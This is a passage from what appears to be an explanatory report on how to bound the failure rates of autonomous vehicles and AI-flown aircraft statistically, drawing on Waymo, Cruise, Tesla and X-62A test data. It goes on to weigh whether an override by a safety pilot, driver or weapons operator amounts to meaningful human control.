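Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain what this kind of confidence means in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. If the true failure rate were worse than the bound, a clean run of that length would have at most a 5% chance of happening. This is different from a 95% probability that the vehicle is better than the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a belief about the vehicle from before the trials.

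AI agents flew the X-62A for just over 17 hours in December 2022. If they never failed, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 3/17, or about 0.18 failures per hour, which is one every five or six hours. Civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is about 180 million times lower. Lockheed Martin's announcement, which I-Connect007 carried, included the hours but no count of failures. The aircraft did not crash, but a failure could also mean a safety trip or a bad manoeuvre.

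The definition also matters for the 14 Guardrails test points. Singletary and colleagues count all of them as successes, which gives a bound of about 19% by the exact formula. (The shortcut 3/14 gives 21% because it is slightly too high for short runs.) But in at least three of the test points, the measured load went slightly past its limit. If those count as failures, the bound rises to about 47%.

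A bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The December 2022 opponents were all simulated, so those hours provide no evidence about collisions with a real opponent.

### Multiplying the layers

Nobody can fly three billion clean hours to demonstrate the civil target, so engineers divide the accident rate into parts that they can measure separately. The calculation for the illustrative F-16 case gave the added risk per test point. As a rate per hour, it becomes

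accident rate = agent's failure rate × chance that the limits miss the failure × chance that the human misses it, given that the limits did

Here the agent "fails" when it creates a danger that would end in an accident if nothing intervened. The figures below are invented.

| Layer | Figure | Clean evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent creates a danger | Once in 10 hours | 30 hours of flying without one |
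| Automatic limits miss it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 deliberately provoked dangers, all caught |
| Safety pilot misses it, given that the limits did | 1 in 5 | 15 surprise failures in a simulator, all caught |

Multiplying the figures gives 0.00002 accidents per hour, or one in 50,000 hours. A team that tested this by flying the whole arrangement would need 150,000 accident-free hours, about 17 years of continuous flying. The layered evidence takes far less testing but is slightly weaker. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 85% instead of 95%.

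The multiplication breaks when one fault defeats several layers. Suppose that once in 10,000 hours a faulty sensor puts another aircraft in the wrong place, and the agent steers towards the real one. The limits use the same sensor, so they miss the danger every time. The pilot's display is wrong too, and the pilot catches only half of these cases by looking outside. This one fault causes

0.0001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.00005 accidents per hour

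That is two and a half times as many accidents as all the independent failures cause together. Making the agent's ordinary flying ten times safer would prevent only about a quarter of all the accidents, while a separate sensor for the limits would prevent most of them. The 3,000 provoked dangers would not have revealed the problem unless some of them included a false sensor reading.

Hobbs and colleagues analysed Have Leash, the hypothetical formation flight, and listed 14 shared causes of this kind. A GPS dropout can contribute to three of their six hazards, including collision and leaving the permitted airspace. A distracted, overloaded or unconscious pilot can contribute to five.

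The layers affect one another even when nothing has broken. Zhao and colleagues point out that improving a car's learned software probably makes its safety driver worse at taking over, because the driver trusts the car more and pays less attention. The limits' success rate also depends on the agent, since a new agent may create dangers the engineers didn't test for. A team therefore cannot put a better agent into the formula and keep the old figures for the limits and the human.

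### What a safety driver's interventions hide

When a safety driver takes over, the trial can't show whether the car would have had an accident on its own. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 hours without an accident and its safety driver takes over 20 times. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate for the car and driver together is 0.003 per hour. Without the driver, the car could have had anywhere from 0 to 20 accidents. If every takeover had prevented an accident, the upper bound for the car alone would be about 0.029 per hour, nearly ten times higher.

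*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem for a software monitor that can brake the car. When the monitor does nothing, engineers can watch what happens next and judge whether it should have braked. When it brakes and the car stops safely, they cannot tell from the safe stop whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened if it had not braked, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on the simulation model.

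*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is an analysis of this kind by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. It covers 6.1 million miles, mostly driven with trained operators on board. The cars had 18 actual contacts with vehicles, people or objects. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its operators had not taken over, and found another 29. So 29 of the 47 contacts were simulated, and a less cautious company could have reported only the 18 actual ones.

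Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to measure safety by the number of takeovers per mile, partly because this gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of accidents. A company could reduce takeovers by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### Evidence from an earlier version

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the vehicle stays the same, but developers keep changing the software, as the X-62A team did throughout its 21 test flights. If a team retrained its agent before every flight, each version would have at most one clean flight, and the exact formula would give an upper bound of 95% on its failure rate.

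Zhao and colleagues point out that the problem is worst after a serious failure, because the developer has to redesign the vehicle, and the redesign can make the earlier data obsolete.

Bayesian methods let an assessor start with some confidence based on other evidence. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and the method assumes the worst about everything else. In their example, which concerns fatal crashes, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. The assessor has to show only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

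Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the goal. In the worst case, the other 10% of the belief falls on a car that is barely worse than a human, which is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. After *n* miles without a death they become

new odds = old odds × e^(*n*(*b* − *g*))

where *b* is the human death rate per mile and *g* is the goal. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The 3/*n* rule gives 275 million.

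The confident assessor needs about 200 million fewer miles of driving, but had most of the final confidence before the driving began. That is reasonable if the early confidence came from solid evidence, such as verified automatic limits simple enough to check. If it came from the developer's optimism, the calculation makes the result look more rigorous than it is.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its invented example, difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because the assessor's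 90% confidence limits how far winter results can support a claim about summer.

They kept the software fixed and left updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier research that reuses evidence after a change to the vehicle itself, assuming the change is an improvement. That assumption is hard to defend for a retrained agent. Reusing evidence is safer for parts that did not change, such as the X-62A's safety trips.

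### Stages on public roads

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only large-scale driving can settle how safe a driverless car is, but a developer should be confident that the car is safe before starting large-scale driving. Strigini, a reliability researcher at City, University of London, noted in a talk that 100 test cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

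Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, suggest that the developer show only that an accident is unlikely during the next stage, then use the results to justify a larger one. A rough version needs only the 3/*n* rule. After a million miles without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is three per million miles, so another 100,000 miles should cause at most 0.3 accidents on average. If those miles are also accident-free, the next stage can be slightly longer.

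California applies a similar idea through separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public. Companies also reach each stage at different times in different places. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in limited form, Austin in 2024.

A short stage can test only for common kinds of accident. In the table, the human rates for the first three outcomes are the benchmarks Waymo uses for the streets where it operates, and the death rate is the national figure for 2013. The third column is 3 divided by the human rate.

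| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | Not published |

A stage of 50,000 miles without an injury crash would not rule out an injury crash rate 16 times that of human drivers. A developer who removes the safety driver after such a stage is relying mainly on other evidence.

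### Waymo's safety argument and crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the benchmark, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo has not published a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference.

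Before each release, Waymo tests the new software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operations, and its safety case argues that this process leaves no unreasonable risk. Some tests compare the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, which is a harder standard than the average driver. Waymo does not use its crash record to approve new software, but the record shows afterwards whether the process has been working.

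This is a sensible way to handle changing software, because evidence about the approval process can remain valid after an update makes evidence about one version obsolete. But Waymo's comparison pools all its releases, so one bad release could be hard to see. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would take about a month, at two million miles a week, for the increase to stand out from chance. A doubling of the much rarer serious crashes could go unnoticed for years.

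Human drivers fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow, so the results do not support claims about driving on freeways or in snow.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a different objection from critics, who say that comparing an expensive new car with the average human-driven one, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo can partly answer this with insurance data from 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. So the age of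 the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Drunk and distracted drivers may explain more, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

Phil Koopman, a car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a media outlet that company dashboards can serve as public relations that play down odd failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Averages do hide such events, which matter to a city even when nobody is hurt.

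The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent check of the crash rates. The institute's researchers collected the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about a fifth of the total. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate, but the sample was small.

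The study also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Better Waymo software may do less to prevent the second kind of crash, because the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop.

The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that companies' safety claims have no common measure for comparison. Even the strong evidence for driverless cars therefore covers only one company's cars on particular streets.

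### Cruise's retreat

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, removed its safety drivers in San Francisco and later had to bring humans back. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

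California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the US within days and recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it returned to a few cities with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

In a crash rate, this would have counted as one injury crash that another driver started, but most of the concern was about what the car did next. A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, but would probably have realised that someone was under the car and kept it still. When a developer removes the human, the software has to take over what the human would do after a crash as well as the driving, and trials with few crashes hardly test that.

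The retreat also shows that a stage needs exit conditions as well as entry conditions. Cruise was expanding when the regulator stopped it. A plan written in advance could have listed the events that would put safety drivers back in the cars, including events that were not the software's fault.

### Cars that still need a supervising driver

Most automated cars on sale always need a human driver. Their systems are at Level 2 on the industry's scale, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising tires drivers and that many trust the technology too much.

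NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, found the same pattern in real crashes. In 211 of the 467 crashes the agency analysed in detail, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the layered formula, the chance that the human misses the failure was clearly high for these drivers. Because the figures come from crashes, they do not show how often drivers stepped in successfully.

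Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings that tell drivers to pay attention. NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the more advanced Full Self-Driving system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

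Raw crash counts can be misleading. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports that companies send to NHTSA, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate the crash rate. In 2024 IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

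Waymo designed its cars on the assumption that nobody would step in, while a Level 2 car depends on a driver whose attention nobody can guarantee. Waymo's cars also have better sensors, drive only in mapped areas, and come to a stop when they cannot continue. Waymo employs people who answer questions from its cars in unusual situations, although they do not watch the road continuously. Because of these differences, comparing the two does not show that removing the human makes a car safer.

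### Aircraft flown empty

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board, so a team can build up evidence with a pilot in the aircraft before flying it without one. Sikorsky did this with the Black Hawk helicopter that flew for 30 minutes with no one on board in 2022. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan cargo plane for about 12 minutes with no one on board, while a pilot supervised from a control centre.

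By the 3/*n* rule, 30 minutes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below six per hour, and 12 minutes that it is below 15 per hour. The flights by themselves therefore prove almost nothing about reliability. They do show that the aircraft can fly without a pilot, and they test things a safety pilot would otherwise cover, such as the radio link and the procedure if the link fails.

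The K-MAX cargo helicopter has a longer record. Two of them flew well over a thousand missions with nobody on board, carrying supplies to US Marines in Afghanistan from late 2011 to 2014. One crashed in June 2013 when its load began to swing. With one crash in *n* missions, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 4.7/*n*, or about one in 210 for 1,000 missions. The software was conventional, and operators on the ground could intervene, so the record is useful evidence about flying without a crew but not about learned agents.

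In the layered example, which uses invented figures, removing the pilot nearly triples the total accident rate. The chance that the human misses a failure becomes 1, so accidents from independent failures rise from 0.00002 to 0.0001 per hour, and accidents from the faulty sensor rise from 0.00005 to 0.0001. Removing a pilot who was much better at catching failures would increase the rate more.

Flying an aircraft empty over a desert test range can reduce the expected harm to people even if it raises the accident rate, because nobody is on board. This is a good reason to fly some aircraft empty early on. The argument doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, which still carries passengers and drives among pedestrians.

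### What the X-62A lends to uncrewed fighters

Cotting, the Test Pilot School's research director, said in an announcement carried by I-Connect007 that the X-62A would let engineers develop AI in parallel with new uncrewed aircraft. A team can make the X-62A imitate an uncrewed fighter that has not yet been built, and fly that fighter's AI agent with a safety pilot on board. These flights should reveal faults such as delays or poorly simulated aerodynamics. They cannot reveal faults in the new aircraft's sensors, engine or wiring, and the X-62A's restricted flight envelope leaves the more extreme manoeuvres untested.

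Hobbs and colleagues treat the AI-controlled aircraft in Have Leash as a stand-in for an uncrewed wingman. They say their safety analysis covers a proof-of-concept flight and is only part of what an operational aircraft would need. Many of their protections ultimately rely on the safety pilot, so an uncrewed fighter would need a replacement for each one.

| What the safety pilot does | What an uncrewed fighter would need |
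|---|---|
| Flies the aircraft after a safety trip | A backup controller that can recover from any state the limits allow |
| Keeps the lead aircraft in sight | A second way of locating it, independent of the agent's sensors |
| Takes over when a stranger's aircraft comes close | A system that detects and avoids traffic, or closed airspace |
| Ends the test when conditions depart from the plan | Software that recognises unfamiliar conditions, or a remote supervisor with a reliable link |

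The backup controller is probably the most important component. On the X-62A, a safety trip can disconnect the agent because a person aboard can then fly the aircraft. On an uncrewed aircraft, disconnecting the agent helps only if the software that takes over is more trustworthy than the agent. After the YFQ-42's autopilot fault, engineers cannot assume that the conventional software is safer.

A team could test these replacements on the X-62A first. The backup controller would recover the jet after each safety trip while the safety pilot stood by, and the engineers would record every time the pilot intervened. This would measure the replacement directly, but when the pilot intervened, the engineers would again not know how the recovery would have ended without him or her.

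The dogfights are weaker evidence for flying without a pilot than they appear. If no safety pilot stepped in during any of the 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing one is about 13% per flight, even if the software had never changed. At that rate, 1,000 such flights without safety pilots could lose 130 aircraft. The real rate is probably much lower, given the limits, the simulations and the careful build-up, but those would not automatically carry over to an uncrewed fighter.

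## Whether an override gives meaningful human control

A safety pilot can make an aircraft safer without deciding much of what it does. In the X-62A's dogfights, the agent chose the moves, and the pilot could let it continue or stop it. This is mostly a question of safety when the weapons are simulated, but with real weapons it also matters whether any person decided to attack a particular target, and whether that person can fairly be held responsible for the result. Diplomats, campaigners and philosophers discuss these questions under the term "meaningful human control".

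### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 about UK government policy on fully autonomous weapons. Ministers had promised that people would always control the operation of weapons. But Ministry of Defence doctrine described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and added that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire using its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry considered this legal if the software applied the laws of war properly.

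Article 36 thought that "human control" meant little if it could describe such an aircraft. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least these elements:

- The people who plan and order the attack know about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will probably do there.
- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
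- Those people are accountable for the outcome.

With an override, unlike the positive action, the attack goes ahead unless somebody acts. Article 36 also denied that setting a mission's parameters was enough, partly because of the nature of law. The laws of war forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. No formula gives the point at which harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 argued that the law depends on people who are free to follow it or not. On this view, better software would not solve the problem.

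### Tracking and tracing

The 2013 paper left "meaningful" fairly vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely, drawing on a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it is their own and would respond to strong reasons for acting differently. Agoraphobia can prevent that response: someone may recognise a good reason to help an injured stranger in the street, but the phobia stops them from acting on it.

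The philosophers applied these ideas to people and machines acting together, which gave them two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its behaviour must change when those reasons or facts call for it, but it does not have to understand anything. Suppose a commander would not attack if children were present. The system must then detect children when they are there, not report them when they are absent, and hold back when it detects them.

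The condition covers situations that have not yet happened, so a good record is not enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that appears to tell wolves from huskies but actually detects snow in the background. It can have a good record and still mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith.

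This account does not require the person in control to be on board or to act at the last moment. It also allows that a system under human control can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is in control of it, which is why she is guilty. Some philosophers dislike that result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, in which a system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not just to the reasons its user acts on.

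The account also leaves designers to decide whose reasons matter and how reliably the system must respond to them, so two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system passes.

### The Red Cross and the American wording

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses on what the user can foresee. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon compares sensor readings with a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Because the law requires people to judge whether their attacks are lawful, the ICRC concludes that commanders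 must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make in the whole area and period in which it is active.

That is feasible only if there are few possibilities. As an invented example, suppose a weapon finds one false match for its target profile in every 10,000 square kilometres it searches for an hour.

| Mission | Area × time | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km² of empty sea for 10 minutes | 0.67 km²-hours | One in about 15,000 missions |
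| 400 km² for 6 hours | 2,400 km²-hours | One in about 4 missions |

The weapon and the person who launched it are the same in both rows. Over land the difference would probably be larger, because buses and ambulances move while the weapon is searching. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For the rest, it would require effective supervision with the means to intervene in time, which an override could provide, but it would also limit the type of target, duration, area and scale, and keep the weapons away from civilians.

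The ICRC also separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. An agent could win 99 fights out of 100 even if no one could predict what it would do in the next one.

American policy is looser, requiring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which analyses policy for the US Congress, quotes a government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The wording does not require manual control. An earlier Congressional Research Service text explains it as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

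Flexibility makes sense up to a point, since defending a ship against missiles requires quicker reactions than striking a building. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest version of the policy for missing a chance to clear up ambiguity, and a standard that gives no example of an inappropriate level is hard to fail. The policy defines autonomous weapons more clearly. Its definition, quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. So the US military considers a weapon autonomous even if it has an override.

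### Controlling the path and controlling the weapon

A human may control where an armed vehicle goes without controlling whether it uses force, or the reverse. The ICRC definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation or in tracking a target that a person has already chosen.

| Arrangement | Path of the vehicle | Use of a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A test flight | The agent flies, and the safety pilot can disconnect it | Simulated shots only |
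| Gripen E with the Centaur agent | The agent flies, according to Saab | The agent tells the pilot when to fire, and the pilot fires a simulated weapon |
| One operator with several uncrewed aircraft | The agents fly, and the operator can redirect them by radio | Depending on the design, the operator approves each attack or can only veto it |
| Car with driver assistance | The car steers, and the driver can take over | None, though a car can kill without one |

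An override does different things in each column. A pilot who disconnects an agent can usually still fly the aircraft to safety. Once a missile has launched, disconnecting the agent has no effect on it, and only some weapons can be aborted after launch. A veto over force therefore has to come before release, however well the disconnect works.

The two kinds of control also overlap. A fighter's gun points forwards, so an agent that steers the nose towards another aircraft is also aiming the gun. Even with missiles, the agent's flying determines which shots become available and how long the pilot has to consider them. In *Written Evidence*, submitted to the UK Parliament, Professor Christian Enemark warns against treating a weapon as acceptable merely because it is not "fully autonomous". He argues that handing over more functions, even if not all of them, might reduce human control to a morally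 unacceptable level.

### The X-62A's safety pilot

As far as the flight path is concerned, the X-62A does well on every account of meaningful human control. People wrote the safety trips and training rules for reasons such as not hitting the other aircraft, and the automatic limits make the aircraft respond to those reasons even when events are too fast for the pilot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count this as human control, because they allow the reasons to come from designers. The tracing condition also looks easy to meet, because the safety pilot knows the limits, has briefed the test point and accepts responsibility for the flight. The team also chooses the place, time and opponent, much as the ICRC recommends for weapons.

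The flights show much less about control over force, because nobody could be shot and the opponent was always a colleague or a computer simulation. A pilot who ends a run when the geometry looks dangerous is judging the risk of collision, which is different from judging whether the aircraft ahead is a lawful target.

By the April 2026 intercepts, the agent was locking onto targets itself. This brought it closer to the choices that matter for a weapon, but the safety pilot's cut-off gave no additional control over those choices. A reviewer who looked only at the override might have missed the change.

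### The Gripen pilot

Sources disagree about whether Centaur moved the controls in the 2025 Gripen flights, but Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Centaur cued the pilot to fire. The pilot was therefore in the loop for the weapon, which meets Article 36's requirement of a positive action.

An override may not meet the requirement of adequate information. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Beyond visual range, the pilot knows the target mainly through sensor data, which the agent also uses. If both rely on the same mistaken track, the pilot's approval won't catch the error. For meaningful control, the pilot would need independent information, such as a radio identification or a controller's report, and time to compare it with the cue. Saab's tests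 sometimes cut off data from command and control. This is sensible for testing the agent, but losing that data in combat would remove one of these sources.

A high approval rate would not show whether the pilot was judging the cues. If ten of the agent's 1,000 cues are wrong, a pilot who approves them all without looking is right 99% of the time. To test the pilot's judgement, the test team would have to insert wrong cues without warning and count how many the pilot rejects. If the pilot rejected all of 30 such cues, the 3/*n* rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the share of wrong cues the pilot would approve. Saab hasn't published any such test.

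### One operator, several aircraft

An operator who supervises several uncrewed aircraft has the same problem, with less time for each aircraft. The FAA's figures for avoiding a mid-air collision allow a pilot nine seconds to understand the situation and decide. If four aircraft need a decision at once and each decision takes nine seconds, the operator does not reach the last one for 27 seconds. Deciding whether a vehicle is a military target will usually take much longer than nine seconds. The operator can avoid the queue by approving requests faster, which makes the approvals worse, or by letting the aircraft act unless vetoed, in which case an aircraft may go ahead only because the operator was too busy to stop it.

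The operator also depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue from this that control is the wrong ideal for such systems. They prefer command as Western armies use the term, where a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle has proposed and tells it to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, or if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey.

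These instructions seem to give the commander control over what matters, but they are much easier to write for an evacuation than for an attack. A vehicle can check a threshold such as "more than 5%", but an order not to cause excessive harm to civilians contains no such number. A human subordinate interprets that order using training and moral judgement, and can be punished. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that giving a machine the same constraints is an unsolved engineering and governance problem.

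*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can respond perfectly to its user's reasons but fail to respond to more distant ones. For example, a group of aircraft might obey every order from its operator while the mission drifts outside what the operator's commander authorised. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns teams of humans and drone swarms, treats control as something institutions share. The swarm can search and map by itself, while people keep authority over rescue priorities, acceptable risks and exceptional cases.

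### The driver

A car driver has a stronger override than any of these operators, since turning the wheel or braking directly changes what the car does. But the tracing condition often fails, because the manufacturer's engineers understand the system while the owner, who is legally responsible, may overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers should find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and should provide new training and licensing if they are not. They would also count changes to the road. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, separate lanes can bring it back under control by keeping it away from them.

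George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure this kind of control in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants overtook slower traffic on a rural road while the software did most of the steering. In every automated run, the software failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit the rider if the driver had not steered away. In one mode, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the software steered alone until the driver applied force, then gave up control completely.

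Drivers reacted sooner with the shared wheel and had more time left before a collision. An obvious reason is that they were already steering. This suggests that continuous involvement may give more practical control than a complete override, although most people would consider the override the stronger form of control.

George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted late to feel less in control, but those drivers felt more in control. The researchers tested 15 relationships between behaviour and ratings, so this result could be due to chance. Drivers also felt better understood when their steering conflicted less with the software's. The participants were young people from a university community who knew that the software might fail, and they had no pedals, so the researchers present the study mainly as a way of measuring control. Still, owners' reports of feeling in control would give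 a vehicle maker only weak evidence that they were.

### The argument that an override is enough

The simplest argument for the override is that a person who can stop something at any moment, and does not, has allowed it. People already hold a driving instructor with a second brake pedal partly responsible for what the pupil does, and an officer responsible for what soldiers do, even though the officer does not approve each step. An override also designates in advance a person who can act in situations the machine's designers did not foresee, which no list of limits can do.

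Military practice offers some support for the view that an override gives meaningful human control. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons, except mines, in real time and can intervene. The usual example is ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes scoring human control on understanding, prediction, audit, override and time, and gives override the most weight.

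That scheme also shows that the argument assumes the other scores are high, since an override is worth little if they are low. Silence amounts to permission only if the person knew what was about to happen, had time to object and felt free to do so. The driving instructor meets these conditions at 30 miles per hour on a familiar road, but an X-62A pilot about a second from another aircraft does not, at least for the agent's next move.

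The human can lack information even when there is plenty of time. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg several seconds before it alerted the safety driver.

Pressure to defer is harder to measure. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that supervision with a power to intervene "is not a panacea", because people favour the machine's answer, lose track of the situation and feel less responsible for what a machine does. Institutions can add to this pressure, because a pilot who wrongly refuses a cue has missed a target against expert advice, while one who follows a wrong cue can blame the system. Operators in that position may rarely find it worth using their veto.

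### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, after an accident, the nearest human carries most of the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

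One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, but later inquiries found that the control room was poorly designed and that managers had put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks.

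Elish argues that the public account gave the operators a larger share of the blame than they had of the control. She does not claim that they did nothing wrong, and their actions did make the accident worse. She interprets the Air France 447 crash similarly, although its pilots also made serious mistakes.

The Uber crash is a harder case for her idea, because an attentive safety driver could probably have prevented it. The driver had more real control than the Three Mile Island operators, but Uber had chosen to depend on her and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That division of blame can seem odd even if she deserved punishment.

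A useful test of whether an override gave meaningful control is whether a competent, attentive person in the same seat, with the same displays, would normally have prevented the accident. If not, the override made the person responsible without giving them control. The test has to use measured performance because designers can easily overestimate how well people will respond, as Boeing did when it assumed that crews would react to MCAS within seconds.

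### Control exercised earlier

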